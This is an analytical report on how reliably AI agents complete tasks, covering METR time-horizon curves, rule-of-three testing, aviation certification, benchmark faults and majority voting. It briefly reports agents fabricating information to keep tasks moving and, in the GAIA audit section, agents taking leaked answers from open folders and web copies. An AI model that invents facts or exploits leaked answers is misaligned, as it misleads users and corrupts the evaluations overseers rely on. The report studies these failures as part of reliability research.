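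Her figures count deaths, but road design, seat belts and other drivers prevent most mistakes from becoming fatal. If Patel is right that a person makes a driving mistake about once every seven years, at 13,000 miles a year that is one mistake every 91,000 miles, or about 1,100 mistakes for every death. People therefore look much more reliable when measured by outcomes than by actions. An agent should be measured the same way as the person it replaces, but nobody has a comparable record of agent use from which to count the worst outcomes.

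Tests that give people and agents the same tasks avoid some of these problems. In *UI-CUBE* (2025), Cristescu, Talmacel and colleagues at UiPath, a company that sells automation software, tested both on 226 tasks in office software. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) took people's success rates from earlier experiments and ran AI models on versions of the same tasks.

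| Task | People | AI models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple steps, such as choosing a date | 97.9% | 67–85% | Cristescu and colleagues |
| Longer office workflows | 61.2% | 9–19% | Cristescu and colleagues |
| Noticing a patient's opioid allergy | 55% (86 pairs of hospital staff) | 100% | *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* |
| Diagnosing and treating fluid around the heart | 40% (5 groups of trainee doctors) | 100% | *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* |
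| Choosing the right driver in a car-crash exercise | 93% (15 groups of students) | 100% | *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* |

The office results are from 2025, so they are weak evidence about current agents. The people in that test had never used the applications, which probably explains why they failed more than a third of the longer tasks. The medical results are for the strongest AI models in the study, and openly available models scored 86% on the heart case and 71% on the car crash. The hospital staff and trainee doctors worked through simulated cases, and five groups are too few to give a reliable rate.

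*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's on the same work tasks. Some agents made up information to keep a task moving. A year later, the gap had narrowed in at least one kind of work. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) had two people attempt each of its software-building tasks, with a soft limit of four hours, and compared them with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. Neither side was consistently ahead, although the agent trailed the better of the two people on most tasks. However, the people could use Claude Code with the same model. The agent's score was also the average of three successful builds, so the comparison is about the quality of finished work and gives little information about how often agents fail.

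No one in these tests came near 99.9% on whole tasks, so an agent could match the people who do a job now and still fall far short of that target. For that kind of work, human performance is a fairer standard than 99.9%, as long as the test covers the same tasks and measures the damage from mistakes as well as their number. Human performance is a poor standard where other safeguards already correct most human mistakes and the agent would bypass those safeguards.

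The main objection is that an agent can make the same mistake far more often than any one worker. At a 1% error rate, a clerk who handles 4,400 cases a year makes 44 mistakes, while an agent that handles a million makes 10,000. But the 227 clerks needed to handle a million cases would make about as many mistakes as the agent, so volume makes the total worse only if cheap agents lead a company to take on more cases.

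The pattern of mistakes is a bigger difference. The clerks' mistakes would be spread over many kinds of cases, and colleagues might correct some of them. If the agent always mishandles one type of request that makes up 1% of cases, every customer with that request gets the wrong result, about 27 a day. A company that notices the pattern can fix it for all future customers at once, which it could not do with 227 clerks who each make different mistakes. But if the mistake can't be undone, the fix doesn't help customers who have already been affected.

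## What the data can show about success rates above 99 per cent

Someone has to measure how often an agent fails, whether a company wants it to reach 99.9% or only to match its own staff. The forecast that agents will complete one-hour tasks with 99.9% reliability in early 2028 is not based on measurements at that level. METR publishes time horizons at success rates of 50% and 80%, and forecasters get figures for 99% and above by extending a curve past the results. The Princeton researchers, who doubt that agents are on track for 99.9% to 99.999% reliability, have no measurements at those levels either.

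### Why METR stops at 80%

In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) wrote that horizons at 99% and above "cannot be fit at all" without much larger and better benchmarks. METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, but its set has 228 tasks across all lengths. The new tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design, and mistakes would have to affect far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% were faulty, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate every agent's 99% horizon as zero.

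Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the curve fitted to the data. The curve has only two parameters, so an agent that gets better at the hardest tasks can end up with a shallower curve and a lower 80% horizon.

The easiest tasks can distort the curve too. Agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. METR's curve gives such failures almost no probability, so a few of them flatten it. In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results to count every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. Although the changed results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to more than two hours.

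METR nevertheless expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same pace. It is still unknown how long the 99% horizon is now and whether it is growing at a similar rate.

### Curves that fit equally well

Ord's formula, which assumes a constant hazard rate, was the simplest way to extend METR's results. In January 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted them with a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical researchers often use to describe how long things last before they fail:

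success rate = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, s sets the scale, and k is the shape. If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. As the task goes on, the agent becomes less likely to fail if k is below 1 and more likely to fail if k is above 1.

Ruiqi Zhao reports that Hamilton found a shape of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. Ten times further into a task, the hazard rate falls to 40% of its earlier value with a shape of 0.6, and to 23% with a shape of 0.37.

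In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his assumption of a constant hazard rate because the fitted curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves the fit. The shape parameters clustered around 0.6 and changed little over the years, so newer models improved by lowering the hazard rate throughout a task.

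The table compares curves that all pass through the same 50% horizon. A lower shape parameter means a higher success rate on tasks longer than that horizon and a lower success rate on shorter ones.

| Curve | Success on tasks a tenth as long as the 50% horizon | Success on tasks ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate (shape 1) | 93% | 0.1% |
| Typical AI model (shape 0.6) | 84% | 6% |
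| People (shape 0.37) | 74% | 20% |

Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape closer to the human one, because its 50% horizon was long but its 80% horizon was ordinary. He was puzzled when the estimate came out similar to those of other models, and he suspects that there is too little data on any single model.

Hamilton also compared the Weibull curve with METR's log-logistic curve. Ord reports that METR's fitted only slightly better, but that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon was a twentieth as long. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, and he calls horizons at 99% "deeply uncertain".

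In its March note, METR made a stricter comparison by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking how well the curve predicted the missing results. The Weibull curve and several versions of the log-logistic curve did about equally well, though the best was a log-logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model.

### A worked example

METR's figures for Claude Mythos Preview show how much depends on the curve. Its 50% horizon is at least 16 hours, or 960 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes, or 186 minutes. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizons at a success rate p are

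log-logistic: h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Weibull: h × (ln(1/p) / ln 2)^(1/k)

The 50% horizon is 5.16 times as long as the 80% horizon. The log-logistic curve matches that ratio when its steepness, β, is ln 4 / ln 5.16, or 0.84, and the Weibull curve matches it when its shape parameter, k, is 0.69. A curve with a constant hazard rate has no other parameter to adjust once the 50% horizon is set, so it does not match the 80% horizon.

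| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate, fitted to the 50% horizon alone | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 83 seconds |
| Log-logistic, fitted to both horizons | 3.1 hours | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Weibull, fitted to both horizons | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Log-logistic with a ceiling of 99.5%, fitted to both horizons | 3.1 hours | 2 minutes | none |

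The log-logistic and Weibull estimates at 99% differ by only a factor of two because the example makes both curves pass through the same two points. When researchers fit each curve to all of a model's results, the curves can also differ at 80%, and small differences there grow towards 99%. With a typical Weibull shape of 0.6, for instance, the 80% horizon would fall from 3 hours 6 minutes to 2 hours 25 minutes, but the 99% horizon would fall from two minutes to 50 seconds.

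The 99% horizons of 2, 4 and 14 minutes also fall between two and 30 minutes, a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks barely differ in difficulty. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time on two-minute tasks should therefore do almost as well on 14-minute tasks, and a tiny change in its success rate could move its 99% horizon from one end of the range to the other.

Errors in the listed task lengths probably make the horizons at high success rates look too short. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts by people fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. If METR lists a two-hour task as a ten-minute one, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a short task. METR thinks correcting for this might raise 80% horizons by about 20%, though it cannot rule out anything from no change to a 50% increase.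 The effect on 99% horizons could be larger, because failures on short tasks affect them more.

### How much the choice of curve changes the forecasts

If the shape of the curve stays the same as agents improve, every horizon doubles as fast as the 50% horizon. Hamilton found that the shape changed little, and METR's curve performs well with a single steepness, so both results support this assumption. If it holds, a forecaster can know how quickly the 99.9% horizon is growing without knowing how long it is.

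The table shows when agents would complete one-hour tasks at each success rate if horizons doubled every four months from Mythos Preview's level.

| Curve | 99.9% of one-hour tasks | 99.999% of one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 5.4 doublings, early 2028 | 12.1 doublings, 2030 |
| Log-logistic | 7.8 doublings, late 2028 | 15.7 doublings, 2031 |
| Weibull | 9.7 doublings, mid-2029 | 19.3 doublings, 2032 |
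| Log-logistic with a ceiling of 99.5% | never | never |

Each additional nine also takes longer with the curves that fit better. It takes 3.3 doublings (about 13 months) if the hazard rate is constant, 3.9 (about 16 months) with this log-logistic curve and 4.8 (about 19 months) with this Weibull curve. Choosing between the smooth curves therefore moves the dates by one to two and a half years, and people who expect rapid progress can accept any of them.

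The ceiling is a much bigger problem for that view. METR added it to allow for agents that sometimes fail even very easy tasks, and set it at 99.5% partly because research suggests that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. With that ceiling, longer time horizons alone would never bring an agent to 99.9%, since developers would first have to remove whatever causes the failures on easy tasks. METR chose the number without much study, and a better model might well have a higher ceiling. But the curve with the ceiling predicted the missing results about as well as the curves without one, so METR's data cannot rule out a ceiling.

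### Whether failures become rarer within a task

Ord and Hamilton read the falling curve as a sign that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task. Zhao argues that METR's curves cannot show this because they compare different tasks rather than the same task at several lengths.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are hard and half are easy. Its half-life is one hour on the hard tasks and 16 hours on the easy ones, and the hazard rate within each task is constant. The agent would complete 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 42% of five-hour tasks. It would therefore seem to fail on 27% of its attempts in the first hour but only 7% of the remaining attempts in the fifth. It would seem less likely to fail the longer it worked, but only because nearly all of its successes on long tasks would come from the easy ones.

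Real results also mix easy and hard tasks. METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Ord had mentioned the possibility of this illusion in a footnote to his 2025 paper.

Zhao proves that a log-logistic curve with a β of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks with constant hazard rates. It could also come from tasks with rising hazard rates. β is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is about a fifth of its 50% horizon. A Weibull fit has the same weakness, because a fitted shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within tasks is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with constant hazard rates, the fitted shape was 0.53, which would wrongly suggest that the hazard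 rate falls.

Repeated runs can help because two runs of the same task share its difficulty. If the runs are otherwise independent and the mix of difficulty is the same at every task length, Zhao shows that

chance that r runs of a task of length t all succeed = success rate on one run of a task of length r^(1/k) × t

If the hazard rate is constant, two successes in a row on a one-hour task are as likely as one success on a two-hour task. If the hazard rate falls over time, with k at 0.6, they are as likely as one success on a 3.2-hour task. If it rises, with k at 2, the equivalent task takes 1.4 hours.

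By the same formula, requiring four successes in a row should make the 50% horizon four times shorter if the hazard rate is constant. The measured factor averages about 2.3, which corresponds to a k of about 1.6, so the hazard rate rises.

Zhao's own analysis found no evidence of a falling hazard rate in any model. For the five leading models in METR's older set of tasks, the 95% confidence intervals indicated a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. Results for the newer set are less clear. Nine of ten leading models had a rising hazard rate in the main analysis, but none clearly did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. METR relies heavily on estimates of human times for long tasks, and in January METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

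A shape above 1 might also arise because an eight-hour task is more than eight times as hard for an agent as a one-hour task, regardless of how the agent's performance changes during the task. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to stop the same task at several points and test agents repeatedly at each. Zhao's analysis also depends on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm. Zhao says that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, although Zhao personally checked the proofs and results.

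The value of k matters when deciding how to divide up work. When failures are rare, two half-length tasks together fail about a third less often than one full-length task if k is 1.6, and about a third more often if k is 0.6.

The answer would not settle the length of the 99% horizon, which still depends on results for short tasks, where there are too few failures to show which curve is right. Zhao reports that Jonas Moss, who also reanalysed METR's data, found that the 80% horizon differs about tenfold depending on whether it refers to a task of typical difficulty for its length or to a randomly chosen one. Users face the random mixture, in which a few unusually hard short tasks are enough to keep the success rate below 99%.

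### The rule of three

Testers can avoid choosing a curve by running an agent many times on the kind of task that matters and counting the failures. A short calculation gives the number of runs they need.

Suppose an agent fails a share p of its tasks and each attempt is independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. After n attempts without a failure, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest failure rate that they cannot rule out is the one for which

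(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an agent succeeds on all n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Rabanser and colleagues ran each agent five times on 26 airline tasks, or 130 runs. If an agent had succeeded on all of them, we could conclude only that its failure rate was below 2.3%, which is 1.6 nines. Success on all 825 of their GAIA runs would have shown a failure rate below 0.36%, or 2.4 nines, so even an agent that never failed could not have demonstrated three nines (99.9% success) in their study.

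These limits are too low, because five runs of one task are not five independent tests of how the agent handles new tasks. If every run of a task gave the same result, the airline test would amount to 26 trials, and a perfect score would show only that the agent fails less than about 11% of such tasks. GAIA would amount to 165 trials, and the limit would be 1.8%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Trials needed, with no failures |
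|---|---|
| Fails less than 10% of the time (entry to level 1 of IEC 61508, per demand) | 30 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time (two nines, entry to level 2) | 300 |
| Fails less than 0.1% of the time (three nines, entry to level 3) | 3,000 |
| Fails less than 0.001% of the time (five nines) | 300,000 |
| Fails less than once in 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours (34 years) |
| Fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours (342,000 years) |

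METR's figure of 300 tasks for each range of task lengths matches the second row. Under the IEC levels, a trial in which the agent gives up harmlessly would not count as a failure.

An agent has to be much more reliable than 99.9% to be likely to complete 3,000 trials without a failure. An agent that succeeds 99.95% of the time has only a 22% chance of doing so, and one that succeeds 99.99% of the time has a 74% chance. If testers allow one failure, they need about 4,700 trials to support the same claim of 99.9% reliability.

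Direct testing can therefore show a 99.9 per cent success rate on one well-defined job. Testing for 99.999 per cent is a large project, and a rate of one failure in a billion hours is far beyond what direct testing can show.

### Why testing cannot show one failure in a billion hours

Software engineers met this problem long before AI agents, when airliners were starting to depend on software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they wrote about it because some safety-critical systems were required to have fewer than one failure in a billion hours.

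*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) concludes that the usual statistical methods need impossibly long tests to measure the reliability required of life-critical software. It also examines reliability growth models, which use the lengthening gaps between failures during debugging to predict how reliable a program will become, and finds that they do not remove the need for this testing. Forecasts of when agents will reach 99.999% success rely on similar reasoning, since they use past improvement to predict failure rates that nobody has observed.

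Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming that two programs fail independently at these levels. If that assumption held, engineers could have two teams write separate programs and design the system to fail only when both do. They could then test each program for about 95,000 hours, show that it fails less than once in 32,000 hours, and multiply the two rates to get one in a billion. But confirming independence would require measuring how often both programs fail together, which takes as long as the test this method was meant to avoid. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, another version of the argument, Butler and Finelli also reject accepting independence on judgement alone.

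*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers other kinds of evidence that engineers might use: reliability growth models, long periods of testing, mathematical models of a system's structure, and arguments from good engineering practice. Together they support stronger claims than any one of them alone, but not strong enough to solve the problem. Littlewood's later paper, *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

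A simple calculation shows why a good record runs out so quickly as evidence. If someone starts with no idea of a system's hourly failure rate, treats every rate as equally plausible, and then sees it run for T hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

T / (T + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has a 99.9% chance of getting through the next hour but only a 50% chance of getting through the next 1,000. A short record can justify a claim about a much longer period only if there were already good reasons to trust the system.

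One advantage agents have over aircraft is that a company can run many copies at once. A thousand copies would need 342 years to accumulate three billion hours, but a million copies would need about four months. That might make lower targets, such as one failure in 100,000 hours, affordable to test. For a target of one failure in a billion hours, each copy would have to face realistic conditions that differed from those of the other copies, and the testers would have to recognise a single failure among billions of hours of work. At a dollar per hour, the test would cost $3 billion, and its result would apply only to the version of the agent tested.

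### How aviation approves software

Aviation regulators approve software based largely on how its developers produced and checked it. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. Engineers assign each piece of software a level based on how serious its failure could be, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). The level determines how many objectives the developers must meet, from 71 at level A to 26 at level D.

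Developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code, and test it. At the highest levels, someone other than the author has to check much of the work. Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Meeting these objectives does not establish a failure probability for the software. The targets of one in a billion apply to random equipment failures, and regulators rely on the development process to limit design mistakes in software.

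*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's writers, who explained that the available methods of predicting software reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". IEC 61508, by contrast, recommends statistical testing, most strongly at level 4, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Approving software based on its development process leaves uncertainty about its reliability. Johnson and Butler report in *Design for Validation* that Britain's regulator certified the Airbus A320, an early airliner with computerised flight controls, while admitting that it could not fully verify the software. Regulators accepted that uncertainty for programs whose requirements people could write down and whose code people could read.

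Little of that process carries over to an agent. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, so nobody can trace a requirement such as "never refund the wrong customer" to the part of the model that carries it out. Checking that tests run every line of code doesn't help, because the model does much the same arithmetic for every request. A developer could use DO-178C for the ordinary software around an agent, such as a program that blocks refunds above a limit. For the agent itself, the main evidence is the record of its successes and failures.

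### Wrong answer keys and leaked answers

Failure counts are reliable only if the tests score attempts correctly. The 24 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues left out of τ-bench had faults such as wrong answers in the answer key and unclear instructions. If the faults had made every correct attempt at those tasks count as a failure, a perfect agent would have scored 52% on the full set of 50.

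Scores rose substantially when Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26 tasks. The agents' confidence also looked more accurate, because a wrong answer key makes an agent seem overconfident when it solves a task and is sure of its answer. Consistency did not reliably improve, which makes sense because a wrong answer key usually causes the same grading error on every attempt.

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as agents improve. Suppose an agent fails one of 1,000 tasks and the key wrongly rejects its correct work on ten others. The test would report 11 failures, ten of them false. Checking each reported failure by hand would catch these errors but miss failed attempts that the key wrongly accepted, so a test of 99.9% reliability also requires checking a sample of the reported successes.

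Leaked answers cause the opposite error. Princeton audited the software that ran its GAIA tests and found three ways for an agent to get improper help. The correct answer was in a folder that the agent could open. The location of some attachments included the benchmark's name, so the agent could tell which test it was taking. Many agents went straight to copies of the answers on the web. The researchers removed the answers and the name, and blocked the common sites that host copies.

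The same audit found faults that made agents look worse than they were. A missing software component made them fail every task involving Excel spreadsheets, and they could open files in restricted folders but had no equivalent way to write to them. Errors that lower scores may not cancel out errors that raise them, and at a failure rate of one in 1,000, either kind could be larger than the failure rate itself.

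Keeping tests private prevents some leaks but does not remove doubt about public ones. When METR left out its public tasks, about 15% of the total, Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because of a few long machine-learning tasks on which it had improved greatly. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the model is simply good at tasks of that kind, so the fall shows how much a few tasks can affect a result.

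### When the agent changes

Test results apply to the version tested. A new model may handle some requests worse than the old one even if its average score is higher.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents' surroundings change as well, because companies move databases, alter data formats and update the tools that agents use. They recommend repeating tests at regular intervals, because an agent's performance can decline unnoticed. A provider may also update a model without changing its name, so customers may not know that the old evidence no longer applies.

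The time needed for testing limits the success rate a company can demonstrate from its own work. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day needs three days without a failure to support a claim of 99.9%, provided that someone checks every result and the tasks are varied enough. A claim of 99.999% would take 300 days without a failure. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 in about four months, so a company that adopted each new model would have to restart the count before it could support that claim.

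## Whether voting, checks and human review can make up the shortfall

A system built around an agent that fails 5% of its tasks could fail only 0.1% of them if it catches 98% of the agent's failures before they do harm. A company could run the agent several times and take a vote, check each result automatically, or have a person review it. If these safeguards work well, the agent's own success rate matters much less than the design of the system around it.

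### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose three attempts at a task each give the wrong answer 1% of the time, their errors are independent, and the system accepts the majority answer. The majority is wrong if exactly two attempts are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If an agent succeeds 99% of the time and its errors are independent, at least two of three attempts will be wrong in about 0.03% of cases, so a majority vote raises reliability from two nines to about 3.5. The failure rate may be even lower, because this calculation assumes that two wrong attempts give the same wrong answer. If all three answers differ, the system can pass the case to a person.

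The formula for two layers of protection with a common cause is an example of what engineers call the beta-factor model, in which a share β of each part's failures comes from causes that defeat every part at once. For a vote of three attempts that each err with probability p,

chance of a wrong majority ≈ βp + 3((1 − β)p)²

If p is 1% and a tenth of errors have a common cause, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.024%, for a total of about 0.12%. The vote makes errors eight times rarer than a single attempt does, but it would make them 34 times rarer if there were no common causes.

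Adding voters shrinks only the second term. The table shows the chance of a wrong majority when each attempt errs 1% of the time.

| Share of errors with a common cause (β) | Three attempts | Five attempts | Unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.011% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% | 0.5% |

Adding more attempts to the vote cannot bring the error rate below βp. Voting can therefore add at most −log₁₀ β nines, which is one nine if β is 10% and 0.3 if it is 50%. The model is simplified, because a real common cause may make only some of the parts fail.

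For hardware, engineers usually work with values of β (the share of failures common to redundant units) up to about 10%. Repeated attempts by one AI model can share far more of their failures. About 65% of Devstral-2's failed attempts at coding tasks were on tasks it failed all five times. If β were 65%, voting would add less than 0.2 nines of reliability.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

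Using different models should help if they make different mistakes. Software engineers tried a similar idea with human programmers, called N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs for the same job and the programs vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts the best-known test of it, by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in 1986. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to programmers reading ambiguous instructions in the same way and choosing similar designs. Later work by Les Hatton suggested that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are not independent.

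Language models learn from much of the same text, so they have even more in common than separate teams of programmers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models. One pair with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so voting may not become more useful as models improve.

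*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on a multiple-choice benchmark of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong, so no vote among the models could have scored above about 98.7%. Each question had nine wrong answers, and if the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular wrong answer. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. Some of the 160 questions may have had a faulty answer key, and the models are now old.

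Newer models show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. If the models' errors were independent, a majority of the 15 would be right 95% of the time even if each model were right only 70% of the time, so weak models in the group cannot explain the low score.

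*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) measured how much models' errors overlap. In the study, 28 models approved or rejected about 1,560 pieces of work whose correctness was known: factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. Each model judged each item four times, once at temperature 0 and three times at 0.7.

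Li and Hai treat each judgement as the sum of a part that all the models share and a part that belongs to one model. The correlation ρ is the proportion of the variation that comes from the shared part. Voting averages out the individual part but not the shared one, so even an unlimited number of voters would leave an error rate of

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a) / √ρ)

where a is the accuracy of a single model and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Between repeated judgements by the same model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a vote of three such judgements was almost no better than one. Between openly available models from different developers, the average correlation was about 0.6.

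At a correlation of 0.6, unlimited voting would reduce a 20% error rate to 14% and a 1% error rate to 0.13%. The second result is close to the beta-factor model's 0.1% for a β of 10%. Voting would therefore add nearly one nine of reliability to 99% accurate models but very little to 80% accurate ones. However, this estimate assumes that very accurate models are no more alike in their errors than weaker ones, which the comparison of hundreds of models contradicts.

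### A million steps without an error

The best result for voting so far is in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), which used the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, and 20 disks take 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had failed to write out whole solutions for more than five or six disks.

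Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a fresh call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each call received the strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. It received no moves before the previous one, so a long history could not cause mistakes.

For each move, the system collected answers until one of them had k more votes than any other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, which is the worst case, then

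chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The model made roughly one error in 1,000 moves, so without voting it would have made about 1,000 errors before reaching the solution. Requiring a two-vote lead would leave about one expected error and a 35% chance of a perfect run. Requiring a three-vote lead cuts the error rate to about one in a billion per move, which gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run if errors are independent.

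The system used a lead of three votes and made no errors. The lead it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer puzzle would not need many more votes per move.

The run needed more than three million calls to the model. The researchers chose GPT-4.1 mini by estimating what each model would cost for the whole job, including the extra votes. More advanced models had similar error rates on single moves, so using them would have cost thousands of dollars more without much benefit.

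The system also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) or in the wrong format. Accuracy fell to about 90% once answers passed roughly 700 tokens, because the model's reasoning had usually become confused and contradictory. These answers were too rare to change the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same moves, and voting cannot remove errors that the votes share.

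### How independent the errors were

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested the model twice on 10,000 random moves and found none that it got wrong both times. This is weak evidence that the errors are independent. At an error rate of one in 1,000, the model would make only about ten errors in each run. If a tenth of them recurred, the two runs would share one error on average, and there would be a 37% chance that they shared none.

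The full run was a better test of whether errors were independent. If they had been, the first two votes would both have been wrong on only one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when the system tried to repair badly formatted answers, and it fell when the system discarded them.

One move took 18 votes, far more than any other. In two of the published wrong answers for that move, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The correct answer was still the most common, so it won the vote.

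Voting fails on any move where one wrong answer is more likely than the right one. A 95% chance of finishing a million moves requires that such moves cause no more than about one error in 20,000. That share is plausible for moving a disk according to a rule, but the overlaps Li and Hai and others measured are thousands of times larger.

Li and Hai found that repeated votes by the same model were useless, whereas Meyerson and colleagues found them sufficient, most likely because the two studies involved different kinds of error. A model that has learned the rule for moving a disk sometimes makes a mistake, and another attempt will probably be right, but a model that has learned a popular misconception will usually repeat it. The failures in the aircraft tests divided similarly into unexplained omissions and reasoned mistakes.

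### Whether the method works on less tidy tasks

The puzzle was well suited to voting. Each move has one right answer, so an ordinary program can compare the votes exactly. The researchers knew every right answer in advance, so they could measure the error rate cheaply before paying for the full run. They also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out.

In most office work, two good answers, such as two replies to a customer, rarely match word for word, so a voting system needs some way to tell whether they mean the same thing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using another language model for this, but that model can also make mistakes.

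Splitting up the work can also go wrong. Meyerson and colleagues tried a more general version in which some agents propose ways to divide a problem and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. But each of these problems has one right answer, and Meyerson and colleagues do not know which kinds of important work are hard to break into such small steps.

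Even when work divides into steps, a model may need to know more than the current state. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models, most of them small or old, on chains of simple operations such as updating account balances. When a model could see less of the history, its success rate fell faster as the chains grew. The Tower of Hanoi is unusual because the positions of the disks and the previous move are all a model needs to choose the next one. In a long negotiation or software project, the reasons behind earlier decisions matter too.

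Software development is an in-between case because computers can check some of the work. *Cheap Code, Costly Judgment* (2026) follows one engineer who let agents write code freely but limited their actions with fixed rules and accepted their work only after it passed automatic checks. A study of one person can show that this way of working is possible, but not how many errors it prevents.

An ordinary program could often do a task where every step has one checkable answer. Meyerson and colleagues accept this for the Towers of Hanoi, which they chose to test reliability over very long tasks. Voting is most useful for steps that need some understanding of language but have a definite answer, such as copying the date and total from an invoice.

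### What automatic checks can catch

A check that catches a share c of an agent's failures adds −log₁₀(1 − c) nines of reliability, so it has to catch 90% of failures to add one nine.

Checks also reject good work. Suppose an agent fails 5% of its tasks, and a check catches 90% of the failures but also rejects 5% of the good results. About 0.55% of the accepted work would be wrong. A person would have to review the rejected results, which would make up 9.25% of all tasks, and about half of them would be correct.

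Retrying is cheaper than sending rejected work to a person, but it does not remove errors that the check misses. Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time and tries again whenever a check rejects its work. With a perfect check, it would almost always succeed within a few attempts. If the check accepts one failure in ten, about 2.4% of the accepted work will be wrong, however many attempts the agent makes.

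How much a check can catch depends on the task. *DIANOIA* (2026) divides tasks by how fully something other than the model can confirm the result. Programming exercises with tests allow complete verification, maths problems allow partial verification, and many open-ended tasks allow almost none. Even complete verification covers only what the tests check, so a program can pass them and still do something its user did not want.

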